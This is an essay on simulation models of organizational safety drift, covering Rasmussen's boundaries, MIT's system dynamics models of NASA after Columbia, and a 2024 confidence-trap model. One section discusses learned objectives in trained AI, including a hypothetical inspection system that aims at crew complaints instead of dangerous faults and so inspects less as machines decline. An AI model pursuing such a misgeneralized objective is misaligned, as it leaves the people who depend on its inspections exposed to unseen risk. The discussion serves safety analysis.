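# System dynamics and agent-based models of safety drift, and whether they can include learned optimizers

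## Safety drift, simulation models and trained components

Safety drift is the gradual movement of an organization's practice toward the boundary of safe operation, beyond which normal variation in the work can cause an accident. People in the organization usually do not notice it. For example, a maintenance crew skips a check on a busy day, nothing happens, and a year later skipping the check is routine. Researchers have simulated this process in two main ways. System dynamics models treat an organization as a few accumulating quantities, such as staff, trust and risk, with feedback between them. Agent-based models simulate the workers and managers individually.

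These models were designed to represent safety drift in people and organizations. Organizations now also give some of the same work to AI systems, whose behavior comes from training rather than from a written rule. Whether the models can include a component whose objective is itself trained depends on what they hold fixed and on exactly what training changes.

### Rasmussen's three boundaries

The usual starting point is a diagram in Jens Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), which shows everyday work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. The organization fails economically beyond the first, and the workload is more than people will accept beyond the second. The third is the boundary of acceptable performance, beyond which the work is no longer safe.

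Two pressures act inside this space. Management pushes for efficiency, which moves the work away from economic failure. Workers look for the way of doing the job that takes the least effort, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures push the work toward the safety boundary. The way the work is done also varies, because conditions differ from day to day and people try small changes to cope. Rasmussen compares this variation to the "Brownian movements" of gas molecules. Because the two pressures bias it toward the safety boundary, the work eventually migrates there systematically.

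A safety campaign can push the other way. In the diagram, it creates a perceived boundary short of the real one, with a margin for error in between. But the campaign works only while it continues, because the other two pressures never stop.

The migration is hard to see from inside. Rasmussen explains that hazardous plants have several layers of defense, so one failure alone does no harm, and someone who breaches one layer sees no effect. How close that person is to an accident depends on what other people, possibly in other departments, have done to the other layers. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. A shipyard had added equipment weight, truck companies routinely carried excess loads, passenger managers let too many people aboard, and operations managers were pressing for time. Each was saving money or effort locally, and none could see the combined effect.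 On this account, removing the act that set off the accident would have done little good, because another would very likely have done the same later.

Rasmussen supports this account with court reports on the Zeebrugge, Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl disasters. These cases cannot show how often drift ends in an accident, because organizations that drifted for years without one, or drifted and then recovered, do not generate court reports.

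The diagram is also not yet a simulation. *Going Solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) made it a little more concrete by giving the organization an operating point that moves continuously between the boundaries, and by treating stability as a matter of how small the movements are. But neither version specifies how fast the organization moves, so a manager can't use either to judge whether the boundary is ten weeks or ten years away. Rasmussen did suggest an approach, which was to study risk management as a control task with feedback, time lags and imperfect measurement. Nancy Leveson's accident model, STAMP, takes the same view of safety. System dynamics already had the mathematics to model such tasks.

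### Stocks, flows and delays

A system dynamics model is a set of differential equations, usually drawn as a diagram. Its main element is the stock, a quantity that accumulates. Hettinger, Kirlik and colleagues (2015), in *Modelling and simulation of complex sociotechnical systems*, compare stocks to pails of water. A flow is the rate at which a stock fills or empties. For example, the number of trained inspectors at a plant is a stock, and hiring and resignations are its flows.

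A feedback loop is a chain of causes that returns to where it began. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change, and a balancing loop counteracts one. Marais and Leveson, in *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, give an example with both. A program to reduce incidents makes a plant safer, so it has fewer incidents. But people need some incidents to stay alert. As the incidents disappear, people stop being alert, and safety falls again.

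Delays can also make a sensible rule dangerous. Marais and Leveson describe a helmsman in a narrow channel who turns the rudder to steer back toward the middle, sees no response because the ship is heavy, and turns it further. By the time the ship responds, it is heading for the opposite bank.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this looks as an equation. Suppose a plant rates risk from 0 to 100. Let *A* be the actual risk and *R* the risk that managers perceive. Perceived risk is a stock, and it closes its gap to actual risk at the rate

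dR/dt = (A − R)/τ

where τ (tau) is the time managers take to adjust. Ford (2019), in *A system dynamics glossary*, calls this pattern goal-seeking behavior: the further the stock is from its target, the faster it moves. The gradual adjustment of a belief is an information delay.

Suppose *A* and *R* are both 20, staff cuts raise *A* to 60 overnight, and τ is six months. Perceived risk, *R*, starts to rise at (60 − 20)/6, or about 6.7 points a month, and the rise slows as the gap narrows. *R* reaches the halfway point, 40, after about 4.2 months (τ ln 2). It is about 45 after six months and 55 after a year.

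Drift rarely comes as a jump, though. Suppose instead that *A* rises by 2 points every month. Perceived risk also rises, and once it reaches the same pace, it stays 2 × 6 = 12 points behind for as long as the rise lasts. The managers are honest and diligent, and they update on the evidence at a steady rate, but they are always too optimistic because *A* keeps moving.

So far the model has no feedback, because the managers' beliefs don't affect the actual risk. That changes if they move inspectors to production whenever *R* looks low. Low perceived risk then raises actual risk, which slowly raises perceived risk until the managers move the inspectors back. This is a balancing loop with a delay, and it can oscillate as the ship does if the delay is long enough and the managers react strongly enough.

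τ and the managers' rule for moving inspectors stay constant throughout. A modeller who thinks that managers get slower or more tolerant over the years can include this only by writing another equation for the change.

### Simulating individuals

The equation above has one *R* for the whole plant. An agent-based model would give each worker their own *R*, tolerance for risk and circle of colleagues. Each simulated worker, or agent, follows a decision rule, which is a formula that turns what the agent perceives into what it does. The modeller writes these rules and runs the program to find out what the group does.

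Rahmandad and Sterman (2007), in *Heterogeneity and Network Structure in the Dynamics of Diffusion*, tested whether this changes the results. They studied contagious disease, partly because innovations, rumors and panics spread in a similar way. A shortcut that one mechanic picks up from another plausibly does too. They took a standard epidemic model with four stocks (people who are susceptible, exposed, infected, or removed by recovery or death), which assumes that everyone within a stock is alike and that anyone can meet anyone. Then they built an agent-based version with 200 separate people and the same average parameters. They ran it 1,000 times in each of ten conditions, which combined five patterns of contact with either identical people or people who differed in how much contact they had.

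In the equation-based model, the epidemic peaked on day 48 with 27.1% of the population ill. The agent-based version, with varied people and a few highly connected hubs, had a similar average peak of 23.9% on day 44, but single runs varied widely. To cover 95% of them, a planner would have to prepare for a peak anywhere between day 4 and day 75, with between 4% and 31.5% of people ill. In 6.8% of the runs the disease died out early, which the equations cannot produce. Differences in how connected people were also affected the epidemic's speed, because well-connected people caught the disease early and spread it fast, and the epidemic slowed after they dropped out.

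Another test in the same paper is more relevant to drift. Rahmandad and Sterman treated the agent-based runs as real-world data and adjusted the parameters of the equations to fit them. The equations fit closely, with a median R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.985 in every condition, even where the assumption of even mixing was false. But the close fit depended on wrong parameter values, and a model fitted this way may wrongly predict the effects of a policy change. Likewise, a drift model can reproduce a plant's incident record and still mislead managers about what a new inspection rule would do.

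The equation version tracks four numbers and the agent-based version at least 800, so the agent-based version is slower to run, harder to understand, and harder to test with sensitivity analysis (rerunning a model with altered parameters to see which of them change the result). Modellers with limited time tend to make room for the added detail by leaving out feedback. Disagreements between models also don't always come from the choice of method. Rahmandad and Sterman recount a dispute over smallpox attacks in which an equation-based model favored mass vaccination and an agent-based model favored tracing contacts. When the team with the equation-based model used the other team's parameters in its own equations, it got nearly the other team's results.

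For these reasons, Rahmandad and Sterman regard the two methods as regions in one space of assumptions, and some models combine them. System dynamics has been more common in work on safety. When Hettinger and colleagues searched for simulation models of safety, they found six that used system dynamics and one that used agents.

### Training and learned objectives

Both methods rely on someone to write the decision rules, but a trained component's behavior comes from training on data or reward instead. A neural network contains a very large number of adjustable values called weights. The training process runs the network on a task, gives the result a score called the reward, and adjusts the weights slightly to make high-scoring behavior more likely. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

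Training a network on a reward does not guarantee that the finished network aims at that reward. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard distinction between the base objective, which a system is trained on, and the mesa-objective (from a Greek word for "below"), which the network may acquire during training.

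Their example is a program that learns to navigate mazes. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score, so the reward cannot distinguish between them. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the program may go to a door, or it may competently navigate to a red object. This thought experiment shows only that a perfect training score does not determine which objective the program learned. Experiments are needed to find out how often real training produces such a gap.

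Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer strictly. It must search internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but searches for nothing, so it is not an optimizer, although the person who designed it was. For a simulation of an organization this definition is hard to use, since what reaches the rest of the organization is what the component does, not how it computes it. A looser pair of terms fits better. A learned objective is what a trained component in effect aims at, which need not be the reward it was trained on. A learned optimizer is a trained component that selects actions to serve a learned objective. (Elsewhere in machine learning the same phrase can mean a trained algorithm for updating neural networks, which is a different thing.)

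Hubinger and colleagues point out that the looser terms can apply to anything if behavior is the only test. Even the bottle cap would have an objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap. Saying that a program has a learned objective is therefore useful only where it helps predict something, such as which way the program will turn when the doors are blue. Hubinger and colleagues also acknowledge a weakness in their own strict definition, since it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

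According to the paper, a network's output no longer depends on the reward once training ends. This affects how a trained component would fit into a drift model. A worker can respond to a changed bonus the next day, but changing the reward of a trained network has no effect on its output until someone trains it again.

### Four cases

A simulated part of an organization can therefore choose what it does in four ways. They are easiest to compare on the same job, deciding which machines to inspect this week.

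1. A fixed decision rule. Inspect every machine whose perceived risk is above 40. Perceived risk changes from week to week and the 40 never does. The plant can still drift, because the rule acts on perceptions that lag behind the facts.
2. A goal that moves by a formula the modeller wrote. The threshold of 40 is now a stock, *G*, and it slides toward whatever level of risk the plant has got used to, for instance by dG/dt = (R − G)/τ<sub>G</sub>, where τ<sub>G</sub> is the time that standards take to slip. What counted as alarming last year is ordinary this year.
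3. Behavior learned under a fixed reward. The simulated inspector has no threshold. It tries different choices, gains a point for each machine that keeps running, loses fifty for each breakdown, and comes to repeat whatever paid. Its habits may surprise the modeller. The scoring stays as it was.
4. An objective that is itself a product of training. Designers reward an AI system for finding dangerous faults. In the training records, every dangerous fault was on a machine that crews had complained about, and the system comes out aiming at complaints. Later the crews get busy and file fewer of them, and the system inspects less while the machines get worse. If the designers then retrain it on the plant's recent records, its objective may move again, in a direction that depends on how far the plant has already drifted.

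The borders between these cases are not sharp. A network that nobody retrains is formally a fixed decision rule, as in case 1, though no person wrote the rule and it may do something unforeseen when its inputs change. The hardest border to hold is between a goal that moves by formula (case 2) and an objective that comes out of training (case 4). A modeller who simulates training has to write that process into the program too, so case 4 could be seen as case 2 with a longer formula. The difference is that in case 2 the modeller specifies where the goal goes, while in case 4 the modeller specifies only a procedure and some data, and has to run the training to find out what the objective is.

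## The system dynamics models of NASA's safety culture

NASA lost the space shuttle Columbia and its crew of seven in February 2003, after a piece of insulating foam struck the wing during launch. Foam had been coming off shuttles for 20 years, and every fix NASA tried had failed. Over the next few years, Nancy Leveson's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built simulations of how NASA had come to accept such known problems.

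Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld describe the drift in *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident*. The shuttle program had lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade without a matching cut in its goals. At the time of the accident, 3,222 critical items had waivers, which are formal permissions to fly with a known problem. More than a third of these waivers had gone unreviewed for ten years.

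NASA's safety review also drifted, losing its independence without NASA ever deciding to give it up. In 1981 NASA set up a safety review panel staffed from its safety organizations. The shuttle program then asked for some of its own staff to advise the panel. A few years later program staff were members, and eventually they took leading roles. By 2000 they outnumbered the safety engineers, one of them chaired the panel, and the program office was responsible for it.

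### STAMP

Leveson's model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), attributes accidents to a system's failure to enforce its safety constraints well enough. Accident investigators have traditionally looked instead for a chain of events, in which one failure causes the next, leading to a loss. A constraint is a condition that must hold for the system to be safe. For example, a lander's descent engine must stay on until the craft reaches the ground. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software mistook sensor noise for a sign of landing and shut the engine down too early. Asking which part broke may not help in such cases, because every part may have worked as designed.

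STAMP represents an organization as a hierarchy of levels. Each level uses standards, budgets and orders to limit what the level below may do, and needs reports from that level to find out whether the limits are working. Shared values and habits also count as control. Every controller, whether a person or a program, needs a model of the process it controls, and a person who supervises an automated controller also needs a model of the automation.

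Accidents often follow when such a model no longer matches the facts. *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture* (Leveson, Barrett and colleagues, 2005) describes an outbreak in Walkerton, Canada, where contaminated water made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. A government water-testing laboratory had closed, and the private companies that took over its work did not have to report bacteria to the responsible ministries. Officials received no reports of the contamination, so they continued to believe that the water was better than it was.

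A STAMP diagram can show that a report is missing, but not why the organization let it disappear. The group used system dynamics to study how such changes develop over time.

### The first Columbia model

Nicolas Dulac, a doctoral student in the group, built the first model as a small diagram of three feedback loops.

In the reinforcing loop called "Pushing the Limit" (R1), outside pressure makes NASA launch more often. Meeting the launch targets counts as success, and success raises expectations, which add to the pressure in a cycle that cannot continue forever.

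"Limits to Success" (B1) is a larger balancing loop around the first one. The same pressure lowers the priority of safety programs, so safety efforts shrink and risk rises. Eventually an accident ends the run of success and lowers expectations, which is how the loop restrains the growth in launches.

The complacency loop, "Problems have been fixed" (B2), is also balancing. Like Marais and Leveson's example of the program to reduce incidents, it describes people putting less into safety as problems disappear. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld say that every system safety engineer knows this effect.

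The loops are more dangerous because they work slowly. Managers would reverse a cut in safety staff if it caused an accident the next week, but accidents usually take years to follow. In the meantime, each uneventful launch looks like evidence that the cut did no harm, so managers cut further.

When Dulac and colleagues ran the model, it oscillated. Just after an accident, complacency is low and safety efforts are high, so risk falls. Complacency grows during the quiet years that follow, and safety efforts decline. Risk then rises unnoticed until the next accident restarts the cycle. They concluded that an organization should examine safety carefully when its program seems highly successful. People see the least reason to look at such times, and in the model, cuts to safety efforts have been building up by then.

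The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) similarly warned that if investigators blame only a broken part and the person nearest to it, the narrow repair leads to a "misguided and potentially disastrous belief" that the underlying problem is gone.

A possible remedy, based on the model, is for someone outside the program to enforce standards. This would keep budget and schedule pressure from reducing safety efforts, which is the link that makes the system unstable.

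The small model is weak evidence. Dulac built it after the accident to explain the accident, so its agreement with the history is not a test. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld say that it applies equally well to the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986 and to many other major accidents. It is therefore useful as a general explanation but offers little insight into NASA in particular.

### The nine-module model

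The group then built a much larger model of the shuttle program between September 2004 and February 2005. They drew on interviews with current and former NASA employees, Leveson's long association with the agency, accident reports, books and the better press coverage. They had also hoped to analyze NASA's formal chain of control, but decided it was "too much of a mess" to be useful. They put most of their effort into the system dynamics model, which they divided into nine modules so that users could understand each one.

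| Module | What it calculates |
|---|---|
| Technical risk | How often anomalies and accidents occur |
| Launch rate | How often the shuttle flies, given expectations, backlog and delays |
| Perceived success | How successful senior managers think the program is |
| Resource allocation | How much of the budget goes to safety |
| Safety status | How much influence and prestige the safety organization has |
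| Knowledge, skills and staffing | How many safety staff there are, and how experienced |
| Safety efforts and efficacy | How well the staff find and reduce hazards |
| Incident learning | How many problems people report, investigate and properly fix |
| Aging and maintenance | How worn the shuttles are |

In this model, senior managers judge risk from successful launches and accidents, while engineers judge it from how many problems their colleagues report and what happens to those reports. Both groups can therefore reason sensibly and still disagree about how safe the same shuttle is.

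The incident learning module follows each problem from discovery to outcome. After an investigation, the organization may do nothing, fix the symptom, fix the root cause, or reject the proposed fix and investigate again. Fixing a symptom lets the shuttle fly but hardly changes the technical risk. Schedule pressure makes symptom fixes more likely.

Leveson and colleagues give diagrams of all nine modules, but write out equations only for a teaching example about news spreading among 100 people. If *K* people know the news, the number who know it grows at the rate

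dK/dt = K(100 − K)/100

When only one person knows the news, about one new person hears it each month. The rate rises to 25 a month when half the group knows, then falls because few people are left to tell. In the safety model, too, flows depend on the current levels of the stocks. For example, one stock is a perceived risk index, and its diagram includes a "time to perceive risk", much like τ in the plant example. Many of the other links use lookup tables, in which the modellers specify how strongly one quantity affects another, such as how far perceived success lowers the priority that managers give to safety.

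### Testing the modules, and the first results

The team tested each module alone before connecting them. Experts on NASA and on safety culture reviewed the modules, and the team ran each one to see whether its results were reasonable. The team also applied an intent rationality test, which cuts a module off from critical feedback loops and checks whether it then behaves as a sensible decision-maker in that position would. For example, without schedule or budget pressure, the resource allocation module should keep safety funding constant. If funding falls anyway, the module contains a mistake.

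A module that passes the test has a coherent rule, but the test cannot show that NASA's managers follow that rule or that the numbers in it are right. The team relied on its experts and documents for both.

With the modules connected, the simulated NASA reacted to accidents only briefly. Concern for safety rose above concern for performance, and people worked on root causes until about the time the shuttle returned to flight. Performance then became the main concern again. Each accident lowered risk only slightly, and risk kept climbing over the long run as the shuttles aged and managers put off maintenance.

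Leveson and colleagues also compared ways of responding to an accident. In their simulations, risk climbed quickly when the organization fixed only symptoms. Fixing only root causes worked best, even better than fixing some of both. They explain that this result comes from the model's assumption that the organization has a fixed amount of resources, so every symptom it fixes takes effort away from a root cause.

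The team also simulated four levels of contracting, from low to very high. More contracting made little difference to risk until NASA could no longer oversee safety and integrate the contractors' work, after which risk rose substantially. The model compares the experience of NASA's safety staff with the experience they need to oversee contractors. Contracting out more work presumably reduces the experience they have and increases the experience they need, but this does little visible harm while NASA has more experience than it needs. A manager who increased contracting step by step and checked the level of risk each time would therefore get no warning of the tipping point.

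The team did not give a percentage at which the real NASA would reach this point. In a later report, *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis*, Dulac, Owens and colleagues (2007) argue that knowing a tipping point exists can matter more than knowing its exact value. That is fair advice for someone designing an early warning system, but it doesn't help a manager decide whether the next contract would pass the tipping point.

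### The Independent Technical Authority

Before the Columbia accident, shuttle managers in effect bought safety work from another office and could decide how much to buy. The accident board recommended an Independent Technical Authority to change this. Under NASA's plan, senior engineers called Technical Warrant Holders would set the technical requirements for a system and approve any changes to them. Their budgets and managers would be separate from the program's. Other engineers, called trusted agents, would help the warrant holders while also working on the projects.

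Leveson and colleagues first tested the idea with a simple scenario in the nine-module model. Risk was lower with the authority than without it, but still rose over time. However, the team had assumed the main benefits, giving the simulated authority highly regarded staff, more power, employees who reported problems without fear, and unbiased reviews that favored fixing root causes. The scenario shows how much those improvements would lower risk in the model if NASA achieved them, but it does not test whether a new office would achieve them.

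In 2005 NASA's Office of the Chief Engineer asked the group to analyze the risks of the plan. The group replaced the module for safety status with one for the authority, whose credibility could now rise and fall. That credibility depended on factors such as workload, training, the quality of safety analyses and the ability to attract respected engineers, and it affected some of these factors in turn.

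Dulac and colleagues then ran the model 200 times, randomly varying the authority's input parameters by up to 30% in either direction. The runs fell into at least two patterns.

In more than 75% of them, the authority succeeded:

1. Its effectiveness and credibility quickly rise to the maximum, in a phase of initial excitement.
2. After a long period of success, people start to see safety as a solved problem. The quality of safety analyses slips, and managers move resources to more urgent work.
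3. The authority's effectiveness declines, then settles at a level that follows the quality of the analyses. Risk stays very low for most of the run.
4. Around month 850, a serious incident shocks the system, and the organization turns to the authority again.

In the other pattern, the authority failed:

1. Its effectiveness rises at first but soon begins to fall, because it lacks resources, staff or support.
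2. The decline reaches a tipping point, after which reinforcing loops drive it down further. For instance, an authority with little prestige cannot recruit the people who would restore its prestige.
3. Accidents begin. Managers now see safety as urgent and pay for more analyses, but the authority has lost too much credibility to make use of them.
4. The staff have more problems than they can handle, and issue large numbers of waivers so that the shuttle can keep flying.

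The failing runs are more useful because they suggest that funding can come too late. The organization responds sensibly to the accidents by funding safety, but the people who should use the money to make decisions safer no longer have any influence.

The figure of 75% is the share of parameter settings that worked, not the probability that the real authority would succeed. A wider range than the 30% the team chose, or less favorable starting values, could have produced a different share. The team also varied only the authority's parameters in these runs, so the 200 results do not reflect uncertainty about the rest of the model.

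In 2005, Dulac and colleagues attributed the incident near the end of the successful runs to the age of the vehicles, which creates problems that are hard to eliminate. According to the 2007 report, the modellers injected an incident near the end of the simulations, so its timing is not a prediction. The runs last 1,000 months, or about 83 years, although NASA planned to retire the shuttle around 2010.

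### Early warnings

The team also used the model to look for measurements that would warn NASA in time. These are called leading indicators because they change before risk becomes serious, unlike lagging indicators, which change afterwards.

A growing number of waivers gives managers only a late warning of rising risk, even though each waiver records a requirement that NASA did not meet. In the failing runs, they accumulated only once risk was already rising rapidly, because staff issue waivers in bulk after problems overwhelm them.

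The number of incidents under investigation responded sooner. At first, the authority's staff can handle extra incidents by investigating faster, which is a balancing loop. As the workload grows, they start to cut corners. Their fixes become less effective, so the same problems return and add to the workload. The balancing loop becomes a reinforcing one without any change in the rules.

Dulac and colleagues call this count a promising leading indicator, but strictly speaking it is a coincident one, because the 2007 report describes it as rising at the same time as risk. It would warn of trouble earlier than waivers would, but not before risk began to rise. It can also make the organization look healthier than it is, because the count falls if people stop reporting problems. The team therefore recommended combining several measures, including independent ones from NASA's problem-reporting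 database.

The best early sign in the model was the health of the authority itself, which was closely related to when risk began to climb. Credibility can't be measured directly, so the team suggested monitoring the authority's continued ability to recruit the best engineers, staff turnover, and job applications. Employees know which assignments carry prestige, so good people may stop applying for a job long before an accident shows that it has lost its influence.

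The same runs helped the team sort about 250 risks, most of which were hard to dismiss. To find them, the team had taken each responsibility in NASA's plan and asked how the authority might fail at it: by approving something unsafe, refusing something safe, deciding too slowly, or making a good decision that nobody acted on. For example, the Chief Engineer had a duty to maintain technical standards, and outside pressure might gradually weaken them.

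To shorten the list, the team first separated immediate and substantial concerns from longer-term ones and from those that NASA's standard processes could handle. About three quarters of the risks corresponded to variables in the model. The team rated these risks low, medium or high according to how much the matching variable changed across a range of successful and failing runs. The authority's credibility varied a great deal, while the age of the shuttles relative to their design life varied little. Relative age was higher at the end of runs in which the authority succeeded, because a safer program flew more often.

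This ranking shows where small differences in the authority's design have large effects, not which risks are most dangerous. A harm that occurred in every run would hardly vary, so it would get a low rating. The rating also could not cover the quarter of the risks that had no variable in the model.

### Dulac's hybrid method

In 2006 another part of NASA, the directorate developing new spacecraft, asked the group for a model of its own. Dulac, Owens and colleagues describe their method in *A Hybrid Approach to the Creation of Dynamic Risk Management Models*. The hybrid method starts with a STAMP diagram of who controls whom, whereas system dynamics modellers usually start with a problem and add feedback loops that might explain it.

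The method has eight steps. The modellers define the hazard, draw the control structure, choose the parts of the organization that affect the hazard, and arrange these parts as modules. They then trace how reports and pressures pass between modules, fill in each module from interviews and data, and test it. Finally, they connect the modules and test the whole model. Some feedback loops exist inside a single module, and others appear only when the modules are connected.

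For this model, the team interviewed 44 NASA employees in 41 interviews, 38 of which included a review of part of the model. Where experts disagreed, the modellers varied the disputed part to see whether it affected the results, and sometimes it made little difference. Before testing each module, they also wrote down what it should do. This makes the intent rationality test stricter, since it is easy to find a reason for almost any result after seeing it.

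The new model represents a manager as a simple controller. The pressure to deliver equals the gap between planned and completed work, multiplied by a number called the gain. A manager with a gain of 0 ignores delays, and one with a gain of 10 reacts to them very strongly.

The 2007 report explains this with a project of 1,000 tasks that should take 100 months. In month 30, the project loses 20% of its capacity. If the manager does nothing, the team completes 8 tasks a month instead of 10 and finishes around month 118. A manager who reacts to the current gap narrows it but never closes it. One who also reacts to the accumulated shortfall gets the project back on schedule, but when the model includes burnout, the extra pressure tires people out and the project finishes late. When the model also includes the effect of pressure on safety work, about ten times as many tasks need redoing.

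In the full model, Dulac and colleagues found that very aggressive schedule enforcement changed the completion time by less than 2% but made the final system much less safe. Giving safety work a high priority improved safety and reduced costs, because engineers had the safety analyses in time and did not have to redo their designs. This result depends on how strongly the model links late or poor safety analysis to rework, a link the team based partly on interviews.

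Another result shows how an assumption can affect a recommendation. In this model too, relying more on contractors made the system less safe, partly because the directorate could hire fewer people overall. The modellers had assumed that a contractor costs more than a civil servant. Some NASA employees who saw the results disagreed, because civil servants also have overhead costs. The modellers answered that NASA could easily change the assumption.

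Dulac and colleagues advise users not to focus on the exact numbers. The model's safety score, for instance, is only for comparing runs, and a score twice as high does not mean half as many accidents.

### What became of the authority

NASA changed the authority after the team modelled it. According to the 2007 report, only three years after Columbia the original design was meeting "policy resistance", in which side effects delay, dilute or defeat a well-meant reform, in the development of the new spacecraft. The idea survived in some form, since the organization chart that the team used in its 2006 interviews still includes lines of technical authority. But the structure was changing so fast that the team's model, which followed NASA's plan of March 2005, already needed updating.

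The early warning indicators had little support from real events. In 2005, Dulac and colleagues wrote that the indicators still had to be evaluated on the real system. Their 2007 report again bases its comparison of waivers and investigations on simulated curves, not on NASA's incident records. The reorganization would have made a later check harder, because two of the indicators, the authority's open investigations and the quality of its staff, depended on the authority keeping roughly the same form.

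### What adapts, and what the modellers fixed

During a run of these models, money moves between safety and production, staff gain experience and leave, and shuttles wear out. Managers become more confident, engineers become more or less willing to report problems, and the authority gains or loses credibility. A feedback loop can also change direction, as happens when investigators become overloaded.

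The rules that produce these changes stay fixed during a run. The modellers decided how much success makes managers complacent, how long people take to notice risk and how strongly a manager reacts to a delay. In the 2007 report, they say that a manager who takes past shortfalls into account "learns" (their quotation marks). This manager remembers more, but reacts just as strongly to a given shortfall at the end of the run as at the beginning.

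The closest thing to a changing standard is a suggestion that NASA's leaders might get used to bad news, so their reaction to safety problems could depend on how far the number of reports exceeds the recent norm. This standard would move, like the sliding inspection threshold *G*, but only by a formula the modellers wrote.

Dulac and colleagues acknowledge that an organization's control laws "may even evolve themselves" and that decision rules are among the parts of a model most likely to go out of date. They proposed repeating the modelling periodically. When NASA's rules changed, the modellers would have to interview people again and rewrite the model's rules by hand.

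## How drift is written as equations

Nobody could rerun the nine-module NASA model from its published diagrams. In *The Confidence Trap in Operations Management Practices*, Bhardwaj and Akkermans (2024) built a smaller model of drift and wrote out every equation. The paper's *Supplement S1* lists 31 equations and 43 constants, so a reader can trace a simulated disaster back to the numbers that produce it.

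### The confidence trap

The model has two organizations. The operator runs something dangerous, such as a chemical plant or a type of aircraft, and the regulator's job is to make sure it runs safely. Regulators have to rely on operators and cooperate with them. Bhardwaj and Akkermans argue that everyday working pressures are enough to produce too much cooperation, even if the regulator has not come to serve the industry it oversees (regulatory capture, a common explanation for disasters). In the confidence trap, years without a disaster make both organizations confident, so the regulator checks less, and eventually there is a disaster.

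The model consists of five feedback loops:

1. **Normal learning.** A new plant breaks down often. Engineers learn from each failure and improve the safety guidelines, so common failures become rare.
2. **Cooperation.** Rare failures make the risk look low, and the regulator trusts the operator more. Together they cut back the measures that would stop a serious event from becoming a disaster. A disaster makes the risk look high again.
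3. **Drift into disaster.** The operator gives up some safety for productivity, until a disaster makes the industry reexamine its practices.
4. **Freezing of standards.** When failures are rare, the industry updates its standards less often, although the equipment and its uses keep changing. A disaster restarts the updating.
5. **Whistleblowing.** If conditions become bad enough, someone inside the operator goes public. This can start a reexamination before any disaster.

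All five are balancing loops, but for cooperation, drift and standards, the event that counteracts the change is usually the disaster itself.

### Failures, standards and drift

Most quantities in the model run from 0 to 1, and time runs in months. The number of common failures per month, *F*, equals 1 − *S*, where *S* is the effectiveness of the engineers' safety guidelines. *S* rises along a learning curve, quickly at first and then more slowly. With the published constants, *F* starts at about 0.27, or roughly one failure every four months. Stepping the equations forward gives about 0.08 by month 48.

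Two stocks describe how safe the work is. *I* is the safety level of the industry's standards, and *O* is the safety level of the operator's actual work. *O* changes at the rate

dO/dt = (I − O)/24 − drift + realignment

The first term pulls the operator toward the industry's standards, with a delay of 24 months. Realignment is the improvement that follows whistleblowing or a disaster, and it is zero until then. (Bhardwaj and Akkermans print plus signs before some losses, including the drift, but they describe these as outflows, so the equations here subtract them.) The drift is

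drift = (P* − P)/P* × O/12

*P* is the operator's productivity and *P\** is society's goal for it, which is always 1. The fraction is the productivity the operator could still gain, and the 12 is a delay in months.

Failures reduce productivity, so in the base case *P* = 1 − *F*. The fraction is therefore just *F*, and the equation becomes

drift = F × O/12

So drift slows as failures disappear. It starts at 0.27 × 0.7/12, or about 0.016 a month, and falls to about 0.0034 by month 48. This is odd for a model of overconfidence, since one would expect the most drift in the years with the fewest failures. In the equation, the operator cuts the most corners while the equipment is unreliable, because that is when it has the most lost output to recover. The equation therefore models pressure to recover output, which real operators may well feel, rather than complacency.

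In fact, if the industry's standards stayed constant, the operator would eventually start to recover. *O* tends toward the level at which the pull of the standards equals the drift, which is *I*/(1 + 2*F*), and this level rises as *F* falls. *O* keeps falling in the simulation because *I* falls too:

dI/dt = (S − I) × F/12 − I/120 + unfreezing

The first term describes the industry bringing its standards up to what engineers have learned. This takes 12/*F* months, which is 44 months at the start and about 150 by month 48. The second term describes standards going out of date as people add new components and find new uses for the equipment, and it does not depend on failures. Unfreezing, like realignment, requires a whistleblower or a disaster. Much of the damage in the quiet years therefore comes from standards aging at the same relative rate while the industry updates them more and more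 slowly.

### From the gap to the disaster

The model compares the actual state of safety with an ideal level, *S\**, which is always 1:

gap = S* − O × I/S*

*O* and *I* multiply because the operator needs both good standards and good practice. An operator that perfectly follows poor standards is still unsafe.

If *O* and *I* both start at 0.7, the gap starts at 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51. The supplement gives 0.7 as the initial level of safety but assigns it explicitly only to *I*. Starting *O* at 0.7 as well fits the published results, because the gap then passes 0.72, the level at which whistleblowing starts, between months 52 and 53.

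The likelihood of a disastrous event, *L*, starts at 0 and follows the gap with a delay:

dL/dt = (gap − L)/24

Against this stands the capacity to prevent disasters, *C*, which starts at 1. It depends on a chain of beliefs. Perceived risk follows the failure rate with a delay of 24 months. Trust in the operator follows 1 minus perceived risk, with a delay of 12. Cooperation equals 0.5 × trust/0.8, where 0.5 is the level of cooperation that the industry considers normal and 0.8 is a reference level of trust. The capacity that the two organizations want, *C\**, and the capacity they have are then

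C* = (1 − cooperation) × society's safety goal

dC/dt = (C* − C)/24

Society's safety goal is also always 1. When trust reaches 0.8, cooperation is 0.5, so the regulator and the operator are content with half the original capacity.

The equation for the disaster is

D = max(0, L − C) × DI

The constant *DI*, set to 100, scales the impact. *D* is zero while capacity *C* exceeds likelihood *L*. Despite its name, *L* involves no chance. The disaster happens as soon as *L* passes *C*, so the same constants produce a disaster in the same month every time.

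In the base case, the whistleblower goes public near month 52. This improves safety slightly, but not enough to prevent the disaster. Likelihood has been rising and capacity falling for years, and they cross near month 63, at about 0.64. After the disaster, perceived risk jumps and the industry reexamines its practices for about 30 months. Safety improves strongly, then begins to erode again.

### What the constants decide

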